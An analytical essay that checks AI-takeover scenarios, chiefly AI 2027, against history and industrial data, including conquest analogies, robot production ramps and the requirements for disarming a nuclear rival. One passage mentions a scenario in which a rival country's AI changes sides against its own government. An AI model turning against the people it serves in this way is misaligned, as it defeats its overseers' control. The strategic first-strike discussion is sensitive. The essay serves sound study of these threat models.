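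Everyone could also see Iraq's weaknesses after the war. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), a Chinese military encyclopedia drew lessons from the war, including ones about the electromagnetic spectrum, deception and logistics. Its lessons leave out the coalition's superior training, although other Chinese military documents call for better personnel. Lacquement (2020), in *The Gulf War 30 Years Later*, warns against mythologizing the war, since rivals responded to American strength by looking for other ways to fight.

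Superintelligence could change the skill side of Biddle's account as well as the technology side. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes one way this might happen. A side that can reliably plan more moves ahead than its opponent can offer it a choice that looks good as far as the opponent can see but turns out badly later. An AI that did this well would lead its rival into more exploitable mistakes, which by Biddle's reasoning would make every advanced weapon more effective. But a rival whose AI was only months behind would also have a competent adviser. Iraq failed to dig in its tanks and post lookouts, and an AI far short of superintelligence could recommend such simple measures.

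### The conquest of the Aztecs

Hendrycks and colleagues make the comparison with the Spanish conquest in a single sentence. They write that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overpower its rivals as completely as the Spaniards overpowered the Aztecs. The argument seems to be that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so its sole owner could soon dictate terms to everyone else, with a technological lead comparable to the one that let a few hundred Spaniards overthrow an empire of millions.

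The Spaniards had a long technological lead over the Aztecs, who had no steel, horses, guns or oceangoing ships. These had all existed in Europe for generations, and some for far longer. The conquest shows how long the campaign took, but not how quickly a country can turn an invention into an army, because the Spaniards brought finished weapons with them. Cortés landed in 1519. The Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan, their capital, in June 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, but he captured the city in August 1521.

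In his short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027* several years later, argues that the Spanish advantage was real but not "god-like". Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He describes military takeover as mainly a diplomatic process in which each victory wins allies for the next battle.

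Native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's force even while he was still fighting the Aztecs, according to the discussion published with the talk. Many came from Tlaxcala, a rival state that the Aztecs had never conquered, and others from cities that resented paying tribute. Spanish accounts may understate what these allies did. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, notes that the Spanish sources present the conquest as a just war and belittle the native population.

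Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, killed a large share of the people in Tenochtitlan, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, and left the city much weaker before the final siege. Most of the Spaniards had already survived it as children. Kokotajlo also discusses the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean between about 1506 and 1513. Old World diseases gave the Portuguese no such advantage there, so his success is reasonable evidence that disease does not explain every such conquest. But he won control only of ports and sea routes, while the large inland states kept their armies and most of their territory.

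The Spaniards could take over quickly partly because they left much of the old system in place. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk points out that they ruled at first through local elites and the existing tribute system, and that direct control took much longer. The closest parallel in the AI scenarios is the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the United States wins because China's own AI changes sides. A leader in superintelligence might similarly find allies inside a rival country, but the rival would need to be as divided as the Aztec Empire was. China is far more unified, and an epidemic is unlikely to weaken China alone unless the leader uses a biological weapon.

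### The American nuclear monopoly

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a country that has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them automatically wins every conflict with a rival that has none. He says superintelligence would give its first owner the same kind of advantage, so that country could win outright before anyone caught up. Alexander mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, and thinks the United States held back because its leaders weren't ruthless enough.

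The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. According to declassified US government figures, the American stockpile held two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The Air Force could have done less with them than these numbers suggest, because a large team needed about two days to assemble each of the early bombs, only about 30 bombers could carry them in 1948, and the Americans had poor intelligence on the location of many Soviet targets.

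In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated for the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the attack to bring surrender on its own or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, but it could still threaten Western Europe, which the United States badly wanted to protect.

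Soviet policy while only the United States had the bomb does not look like that of a defeated country. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States responded with an airlift. The Soviet bomb program continued, with help from spies inside the American one.

This history only partly tests Alexander's claim, because the country in his argument is willing to use its weapons. Japan did surrender within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but by then it had lost most of its navy, its cities were in ruins and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. The Harmon committee assumed that the United States would use its bombs and still did not expect a quick victory. The result might have been different with 1,000 bombs, but the United States did not have that many until after its nuclear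 monopoly had ended.

The comparison looks worse for a lead as short as the three months Alexander imagines. Three months after Hiroshima, the United States had about two bombs. It knew how to make more and had shown that they worked, but it still needed about three years to build up to 50. Much of the delay came from shortages of plutonium and uranium and from trained people going home after the war.

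The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when China was close to its first nuclear test. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the American government seriously considered crippling the Chinese program. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The case shows that a country can choose not to act even when it has an enormous lead and little time left to use it.

### Could AI compress the decades?

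The three cases answer the three questions very differently:

| Case | Size of the lead | Time to turn it into usable force | Could the loser retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | About 12 to 30 years, depending on the weapon | About 7 years for the stealth aircraft, then 5.5 months to move forces to the Gulf | No |
| Aztec Empire, 1519–1521 | Centuries or more | None for the weapons; more than 2 years for the campaign | No |
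| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | 4 years | 3 years from the first test to 50 bombs | No, but its army threatened Western Europe |

The scenario writers' best reply is that past weapons programs were slow because people did the research. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine going from horses and trenches to modern tank armies in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. If progress were that fast, a short lead in AI would produce a long lead in weapons, and the pace of past programs would be irrelevant.

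A simple calculation shows how much speed this requires. Suppose that the leader's weapons research runs *s* times faster than normal once it has superintelligence, and that the rival's research runs at normal speed until the rival gets superintelligence *L* years later. Measured in years of normal progress, the leader is then ahead by

(*s* − 1) × *L*

If research runs at ten times normal speed, a three-year lead becomes a 27-year gap, but a one-year lead becomes a gap of only nine years and a three-month lead a gap of a little over two. Research would have to run about 80 times faster than normal to turn a three-month lead into a 20-year gap. The gap will be larger than the formula gives if research keeps getting faster, and smaller if the rival uses its weaker AI for weapons research before it gets superintelligence.

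This gap is still only in designs. At ten times the normal speed, the seven years that the stealth aircraft took would become about eight months, but only if flight tests, tooling and pilot training sped up as much as the design work. There is some historical reason to doubt that they would, since in 1946 the United States had a working bomb design but was still short of the material and people to make more bombs. But a superintelligence might choose weapons that are easy to build, or that need no building at all, and the three cases can't rule that out.

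Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The United States is building 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first deploys, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years ahead of what anyone would have expected by the end of that submarine's planned life. But a navy wouldn't necessarily have the new sensors in the water by then. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom they interviewed, thinks AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it, not on the technology.

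They also report that experts disagree about whether AI will speed up science much. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, whose goal is to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. This goal and Aschenbrenner's "century in a decade" both use a round tenfold figure, and neither is based on measurements of how fast weapons research has sped up.

The fastest of the three cases is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. It began as an Army program in August 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, at a cost of about 0.4 percent of US GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. So people can go from physics to a revolutionary weapon in three years if a government pays enough and the physics works. With AI, building a single weapon in a year or two doesn't seem impossible. There is much less historical support for producing large numbers of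 it in that time, although wartime factories did sometimes convert very quickly.

The choice of cases also favors the scenario writers, who picked contests that ended in dominance or could have done so. The United States had a large technological lead in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost control of both. Even the Gulf War left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. The stockpile figures are still a useful check on the idea that having a weapon means having enough of it, so the military historian Michael Howard goes too far for this question when he calls it unwise, in *How Much Can Technology Change Warfare?*, to look to history for "lessons" at all. But no past case involves research at ten times the normal speed, or a winner who disarmed a rival that had nuclear weapons, so evidence on both points has to come from elsewhere.

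### Economic strength and single weapons

Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have, and they question whether a decisive weapon is the right thing to look for. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to let sailors find their longitude. Its inventors had merchant shipping in mind, but it also allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships did the same for European armies in the 19th century, as did quinine, which protected soldiers against malaria.

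Changes of this kind were usually slow. John Harrison's chronometer passed its first sea trial in 1761–62, but the Royal Navy did not issue chronometers routinely until the 1820s. Pruet and colleagues think the early Cold War is the closest comparison for AI. Governments in that period needed decades, new academic disciplines and a good deal of luck to adjust to the new weapons. Pruet and colleagues' employer sells a general-purpose technology and has some interest in this view of history, but the examples come from historians with no stake in AI.

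AI is as general-purpose as any technology so far, so the argument doesn't make it less important, but it does suggest that the largest effects would come through the economy, and therefore later. Aschenbrenner makes a version of the same argument. He thinks AI could plausibly push growth into the tens of percent a year, so that within at most a decade the leader's economy would dwarf those of its rivals. If the leader grew by 30 percent a year and a rival by 3 percent, then relative to the rival's economy, the leader's would double in three years and grow about tenfold in ten. The tenfold change takes much longer than the one to three years in his Gulf War comparison.

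The calculation also assumes that the rival never reaches the same growth rate. If the rival started growing at 30 percent a year one year after the leader, the leader would gain about 26 percent relative to the rival in that year and nothing after that.

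## Robot production forecasts compared with factory output

If economic size matters more than any single weapon, the date when AI decides the military balance depends on how fast a country could expand its factories. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the planners' target implies that robot output doubles every five or six weeks. In the race ending, a robot economy that had to supply itself would double about once a year. A lead of a few months could become an overwhelming industrial advantage at the first rate, but would be worth much less at the second.

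### The arithmetic of a million robots a month

The slowdown calculation starts from US car production of about a million a month. In February 2028, OpenBrain starts converting a tenth of the country's car plants, which might yield 100,000 robots a month, one for each car they used to make. Planners expect a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

Going from 100,000 to a million takes 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). If "mid-year" means four or five months after February, each doubling must take five to six and a half weeks. The doublings would actually have to be faster, because in February OpenBrain has only started on the plants and they aren't making robots yet. At the one-year doubling time, the same tenfold rise would take 3.3 years and end in mid-2031.

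Conversion and trade are supposed to close this gap. A car plant already has a building, a power connection and trained workers, so converting it gives a one-time jump in robot output that doesn't depend on how many robots already exist. But if a plant makes one robot for each car it used to make, a million robots a month would take every car plant in the country, or the equivalent in other industries. Through trade, a young robot economy can buy steel, motors, chips and electricity instead of making them all itself, by outbidding the companies that make cars and washing machines. *AI 2027* describes this effect in a footnote as huge at first and fading once the robot economy needs more than the human economy can sell it.

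A tenfold rise in five months is equivalent to a 250-fold rise in a year. An economy that copies itself once a year only doubles in that time, so nearly all of the growth would have to come from trade with the outside economy. In its first year, the robot economy would therefore be mostly existing industry making a new product, and past industrial conversions are the best available comparison.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that their ramp is faster than any past conversion. They think it plausible because superintelligences would run it, telling each worker by video call which piece to install while tracking every part at every supplier. They also cite Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the normal time, though they take this "with a massive grain of salt". Musk's company put that data center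 in an existing building and filled it with finished chips. The project didn't speed up chip production, and a robot maker would have to build its main product rather than buy it finished.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a robot. The million units include humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialized factory equipment, some of it stationary. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, that the world made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly robot vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. The world therefore already makes more than a million simple robots a month. But the new robots in the scenario match or exceed human dexterity for most movements by May 2028, and the closest existing products are humanoids, of which the world made about 16,000 in 2025. A million a month, or twelve million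 a year, would be 750 times as many.

### How fast could a robot economy double?

The fullest argument for very fast growth comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the process into three stages:

- AI directs human workers, who still do the physical work. Output could grow tenfold within a few years.
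- Robots replace the human workers. With current physical technology, the factories and robots together could copy themselves about once a year.
- Very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. These might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar regard as very speculative.

The robot zones in *AI 2027* start in the first stage, with AIs instructing workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and are well into the second stage by 2029. The one-year figure in the two works is effectively one estimate, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that they "basically agree with" a shorter treatment by Forethought.

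Besides the starting rate, the growth model needs an estimate of how much production improves with practice. Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, also called Wright's law, under which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If robots and the machines that make them get cheaper in this way, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take about 4.5 years instead of ten. An infinite number would take only five years, so physical limits must break the pattern at some point. Practice helps much less at the start, since the first 3.3 doublings, a tenfold increase, would still take about 2.6 years instead of 3.3.

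A reader asked whether a superintelligence would need less practice. A co-author guessed that it might learn ten times as much from each robot, a one-time gain after which the usual pattern would resume. As an illustration, not a forecast, he supposed that human-level intelligence would reach a one-month doubling time at 100 billion robots and superintelligence at 10 billion. Still, the planners in *AI 2027* expect to nearly reach that doubling time with fewer than a million robots.

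Another reader proposed skipping conventional robots and engineering something like fruit flies, which can double their mass every one to three days, then fusing them into larger working animals. *AI 2027* mentions algae that double twice a day. These examples show that physics allows very fast copying, but they are little help in forecasting production in 2028, because nobody has built anything of the kind and a superintelligence would have to invent the biology first.

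Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached the one-year figure by a different method. Damon Binder works at Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from every other industry in 2017, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He then replaced all human labor with robots and computer chips and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow, using a method devised by John von Neumann. A version with a single industry shows the idea:

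growth rate = share of output left to reinvest ÷ capital needed per unit of yearly output

In an invented example, a factory needs buildings and machines worth 60 cents for each dollar of goods it makes a year, and keeps 42 cents of each dollar after paying for materials, energy and repairs. If the owner reinvests all 42 cents, the factory grows at 70 percent a year (0.42 ÷ 0.60) and doubles in about a year. Real economies grow far more slowly because extra machines are useless without workers to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Cheap robots remove the limit set by the number of workers. Binder gets a doubling time of about 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output, and well under two years if it reinvests everything but has to wait for construction.

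Binder's model assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so it is good evidence that a one-year doubling time needs no exotic inventions. As he points out, the true ceiling could be higher. However, the one-year figure applies to an economy that is already automated. When he modeled the transition from today's economy, total production took several years to double, and robot output went from near zero to tens of millions of units "within a few years". If AGI had arrived when he wrote, in August 2026, that would be in line with a million robots a month around the end of the decade.

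### Parts, machine tools, materials and energy

Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, are the main obstacle in Binder's model of the transition. Factories need them to make both robots and more machine tools, and there are too few to do both quickly. He expects prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Electricity generation is also slow to expand, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. In his model, generation doubles in about four years and then again in two.

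Raw materials matter much less. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

Energy and materials would not stop factories from reaching a million robots a month. A year's output at that rate, 12 million humanoids of 70 kilograms each, would weigh about 840,000 tonnes, perhaps 4 percent of the weight of the cars the United States builds in a year. If each robot drew half a kilowatt around the clock, they would use about 6 gigawatts, a little over 1 percent of average US electricity consumption. Energy and materials would limit production later, when the robot economy approached the size of the human one.

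The harder limit is the supply of precision reducers, the sets of gears between a robot's motors and joints. Electric motors spin fast with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each major component with the number in a typical robot. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. But if every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, and some factories would have to stop making other machines. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies built similar hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

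Making reducers does not require the extreme precision of chipmaking, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Building twelve million humanoids a year would take about 24 times the present output, near the top of that range. A superintelligence might design around the problem with wheels, simpler grippers or new kinds of motor. Binder thinks a very capable AI could do a great deal with simple hands, and the American company Physical Intelligence has already done high-precision tasks with them. These designs would probably be less dexterous than the robots in *AI 2027*.

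### American factories in the Second World War

*AI 2027* compares its robot buildup with the conversion of civilian factories in the Second World War. The annual figures from official US statistics are these:

| Year | US military aircraft built | Change from the year before | Passenger cars built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | About 6,000 | | About 3.7 million |
| 1941 | About 19,000 | 3.2 times | About 3.8 million |
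| 1942 | About 48,000 | 2.5 times | About 220,000 |
| 1943 | About 86,000 | 1.8 times | Fewer than 1,000 |
| 1944 | About 96,000 | 1.1 times | Fewer than 1,000 |

Aircraft output rose 16-fold in four years, an average of one doubling a year. The best-known industrial mobilization therefore ran at about the pace that the growth models give for a robot economy. Total weight grew faster than the number of planes because the planes also got heavier.

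American aircraft companies had been expanding for two years when the government ended civilian car production in February 1942. French and British orders had already paid for some new engine plants by May 1940, when President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. Many of the planes built in 1942 came from factories that had never made a car.

The converted plants took longer to produce in volume. General Motors set up a division in January 1942 to build Grumman's naval planes in five of its East Coast plants. The division's first Wildcat fighter flew about seven months later, but it didn't reach volume production until 1943. It eventually built more than 13,000 planes. Ford started from an empty site at Willow Run, Michigan, breaking ground in spring 1941 on a plant to build B-24 bombers on an assembly line. It had finished only a few dozen by the end of 1942. Ford lacked housing for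 its workers, many of them quit, and the Air Force kept changing the design. The plant built more than 400 bombers in its best month in 1944, about three years after construction began.

Both companies were good at mass production, and the government would buy everything they could make, but they still needed at least seven months to finish a first plane and about another year to build large numbers. A conversion that started in February 2028 and followed the General Motors schedule would produce its first robots in September 2028 and large numbers in 2029.

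### Shells and drones since 2022

Artillery shells are much simpler than aircraft, but expanding their production has still taken years. The United States made about 14,000 standard 155-millimeter shells a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Army aimed to make 100,000 a month by the end of 2025, but was making only about 40,000 in mid-2025. The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells in the year to March 2024 and delivered about half. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall broke ground on a new shell plant in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025, but did not plan to reach the full rate of 350,000 a year until 2027.

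Besides shell bodies, production required explosives and propellant. The United States had not made TNT since the 1980s and had to order a new plant, and European companies were short of the nitrocellulose used in propellant. Manufacturers also waited for long contracts before building factories that might stand idle after the war. Better management could have resolved the contract delays faster than it could have built a chemical plant.

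Ukraine's drone production exceeded its government's promise of a million a year, which had been mocked. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) quotes the president in July 2026 as setting a new goal of 20 million. Output in 2024 was roughly 2 million, so reaching 10 million means about a fivefold increase in two years, or a doubling every ten months. Zelensky has an interest in a high number, but a separate estimate is close to his. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* says Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, which are small craft that a pilot steers through a video feed, usually into a target.

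Production of FPV drones could grow so quickly because it barely needed factories. Small workshops assembled the drones from motors, batteries and circuit boards that Chinese companies already made in enormous numbers for hobbyists. In effect, Ukraine was buying from an existing industry, which is the kind of trade that *AI 2027* relies on for its robots. Production of larger drones has grown more slowly. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts production of long-range drones at about 300 a day, or 110,000 a year, which is about 1 percent of Zelensky's total.

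Denain and Rivière measured how fast output grew after a sudden surge in demand in several such cases. Converting their yearly growth rates into doubling times puts all of them on the same scale as the scenario:

| Case | Yearly growth after the surge | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 times | 5.4 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47 times | 5.6 months |
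| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and European shells, since 2022 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| World FPV drones, since 2022 | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| Robots in the *AI 2027* slowdown ending | 250 to 1,000 times | 5 to 6.5 weeks |

The world figure for FPV drones is far below Ukraine's growth because it includes producers that were not at war. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry. Rubber and tank output took about four times as long to double as robot output would in the scenario. The table shows how unusual the scenario's pace is, but it can't show that the pace is impossible, since nobody has tried it with superhuman planners.

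### Robot shipments and China's share

Industrial robots, mostly fixed arms that weld, paint and move parts, are a mature product. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, companies installed more than 600,000 of them worldwide in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024. China installed 354,000, or 59 percent of the total, and the United States fewer than 38,500. The federation, an industry body, expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7 percent a year. At that rate, annual installations would double in ten years.

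Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, and China's lead is larger. Fortune (2026) cites estimates of more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, about 85 percent of them Chinese. The Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports a count by the market research company IDC. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives another, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports a third, by Smart Analytics Global. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), in the state newspaper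 Global Times, reports the highest count, from a Chinese industry committee.

| Count | Humanoids shipped worldwide, January to June 2026 | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global (TechRepublic) | About 19,100 | More than 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | Top two companies, both Chinese: about 74% |
| IDC (TechNode) | Nearly 25,000 | 77.9% |
| Chinese industry committee (Tao and Zhang) | More than 40,000 from China alone | 97% |

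The counts probably differ on which machines qualify as humanoids, for example whether to include robots with arms and a head on a wheeled base. By every count, more humanoids shipped in six months than in all of 2025. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 in 2026 and Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000, which would be three to four and a half times the 2025 total.

If output started at 50,000 robots a year in 2026 and kept doubling every six months, it would pass 12 million a year in about mid-2030, two years after the planners in *AI 2027* expect it. Industry forecasts are far lower, though they don't account for superhuman AI. IDC now expects about 750,000 humanoids in 2030, up from the 510,000 it expected in April.

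Most of these robots do little productive work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together roughly 4,000 robots. The share doing practical work is rising, since an earlier analysis by IDC (2026) put more than 85 percent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Chinese customers bought more than 85 percent of the world's humanoids, according to the Smart Analytics Global count. Chinese factories are therefore gaining most of the production experience that experience curves link to lower costs.

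### What robots can do now

Robots need to become much more useful before anyone would want a million a month. According to Binder, today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. A few humanoids already work in factories. Counterpoint Research reports that groups of AGIBOT's G2 robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and that the Chinese company Galbot announced successful tests on battery maker CATL's lines. But factory work demands high reliability. A robot that handled one part a minute and succeeded 96 percent of the time would need help about every 25 minutes, and one person could perhaps look after a handful of such robots. The tasks closest to practical use, such as moving, sorting and inspecting parts, are easier than building another robot.

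Binder writes that general-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, which is promising for models that weren't built mainly for robots. They mostly make the high-level decisions, while other systems handle the fine movements, which they learn from recordings of people operating machines by remote control.

Software may not limit robots for long if AI improves as fast as the scenarios expect. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work includes tasks that need spatial reasoning and real-time control. He also points out that capable hardware has long existed, as people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, when they used them to handle radioactive material. If he is right, AGI would soon bring useful robots, and the number of robots would become the main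 constraint.

### Which delays could a superintelligence remove?

Denain and Rivière forecast robot production by assuming that robots suddenly become useful enough for most manual work at the end of 2027 and that funding is unlimited. By the end of 2030, they think, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. A rate of 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Drone production would grow faster, to 100 to 200 million a year, because it depends less on special factories. *AI 2027* has a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, which is slightly above the plausible range for humanoids, and it reaches that rate two to two and a half years before the end of 2030.

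However, the Epoch AI forecast assumes that people run the factories and that robots don't help build more robots. Neither assumption would hold with a superintelligence. How much it could speed up production depends on how much of the delay comes from problems it could fix.

Much of the trouble at Willow Run was organizational. A superintelligence could train new workers on the job, settle the design early and notice a late supplier before the assembly line stopped. It could also find spare capacity in thousands of small machine shops that no human manager would have time to call. *AI 2027* is most persuasive on this point. Converting a factory is no longer very slow, even with human managers. Denain and Rivière give 6 to 10 months for refitting an American car plant, and one of their examples, Ford's Louisville plant, took 8 to 10 months to switch to electric vehicles. Building a new factory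 takes two years or more in most Western countries, but Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months.

To reach a million robots a month by mid-2028, OpenBrain would have to refit all of America's car plants at once, in under five months rather than nine, and run every line at full speed from its first day. Cutting the refit time nearly in half seems achievable for a superhuman manager. Starting every line at full speed is much less plausible, because new lines have defects that nobody can find before the machines run. The end-of-2028 date in the race ending leaves enough time for refits at ordinary speed, as long as the zones get permits and workers quickly.

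The calculation also assumes that a car plant could make as many robots as cars. To test this, Denain and Rivière looked at RoboFab, a factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics. They reduced its stated target by 40 percent because it was probably optimistic, which gives 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so the assumption is reasonable. However, RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, against a target of 10,000.

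A superintelligence has less control over the supply of machine tools, reducers and electricity, which depends on machines that have to be built first. It could schedule the existing machines better, run them at night with robots, and redesign the robot to use fewer scarce parts. But the new design would need testing, and the replacement parts would need their own production lines. Shell production went slowly for the same reason, since steel shell bodies didn't help an army that was short of explosives.

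Production of a million general-purpose robots a month therefore looks very unlikely by mid-2028, even if the AI arrives on schedule, and still unlikely by the end of that year. With a superhuman AI manager from early 2028, 2029 or 2030 seems more realistic, with wide uncertainty in both directions. The date would be earlier if most of the units were simple machines or drones, and later if the robots had to be as dexterous as people.

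A lead in AI gives a larger advantage when output doubles faster. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. At that rate, a three-month lead, about what OpenBrain has over DeepCent in the race ending, would give the leader only 19 percent more output (2 to the power of 0.25). If output doubled every six weeks, the same lead would give it about 4.5 times as much. Whether a short lead in AI could become a large lead in weapons therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, and the evidence from factories favors the longer one for at least the first year or two.

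These comparisons assume that both countries start with equal industries, but China's is larger. It built more than 30 million vehicles in 2025, about 2.5 million a month. By the arithmetic in *AI 2027*, converting a tenth of its vehicle plants would yield 250,000 robots a month, compared with 100,000 for the United States. If output doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of about 16 months to match China's output. China also makes most of the world's humanoids and many of the parts for them, which it could stop exporting in a crisis. An American lead in AI would have to be long, or make American factories much more productive than Chinese ones, to overcome these advantages.

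Some weapons would need far fewer factories. *AI 2027* suggests that a few thousand undersea drones could be enough to follow a rival's nuclear submarines. If these were as easy to build as Ukraine's long-range drones, a country matching Ukraine's current production rate could build 3,000 in about ten days. They would be much harder to build, but even at a hundredth of that rate, 3,000 would take less than three years and would not require a robot economy. The main uncertainty is whether the drones could find and follow the submarines.

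## Technical studies of how soon nuclear deterrence could fail

The scenarios describe several ways AI would defeat nuclear forces, including drones that follow submarines. *AI 2027* also includes small drones smuggled into a rival's territory and new interceptors for intercontinental missiles. Engineers and defense analysts have argued about most of these ideas since the Cold War, so there are published estimates to check the scenarios against, but they differ widely. The most detailed recent studies of submarines predict that they will stay hidden for at least 20 years, while the most detailed opposing case estimates that finding them would take two to four years.

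### What a first strike has to achieve

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that a country would have to do at the same time to disarm a nuclear rival:

- stop the rival from launching on warning, which means firing its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land
- find all its missile submarines at sea and destroy them within minutes
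- find and destroy its mobile launchers, the trucks that carry long-range missiles
- destroy its missile silos, which takes almost a direct hit
- shoot down any missiles that survive
- overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use weapons that kill millions of civilians

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that physics allows all six and that cost has been the obstacle. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to design and manufacture by the mid-2030s. He assumes that AI can do most engineering and office work, without necessarily being superintelligent, and that the rival is far behind.

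Silos have become much more vulnerable without advanced AI. In their 2017 article "The New Era of Counterforce", Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy and sensors were making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. In a summary for the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. An attacker in 1985 would have needed about 25 warheads to have the same chance of destroying a silo as one modern warhead. If warheads failed independently, two modern warheads per silo would destroy 99 percent of silos, leaving about two out of 200.

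Accurate missiles can also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale cites a 1986 study that estimated 2.2 to 14.9 million deaths from fallout after an attack on American silos. He thinks precise, low-yield weapons could reduce the toll to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. But a rival can save its silo-based missiles by launching them before the attack hits, and it can hide other weapons.

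### Why one survivor matters

Most military operations can succeed without destroying every target, but a disarming strike can't. Suppose a rival has 10 missile submarines at sea and the attacker catches each one with probability 0.95. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of catching all of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

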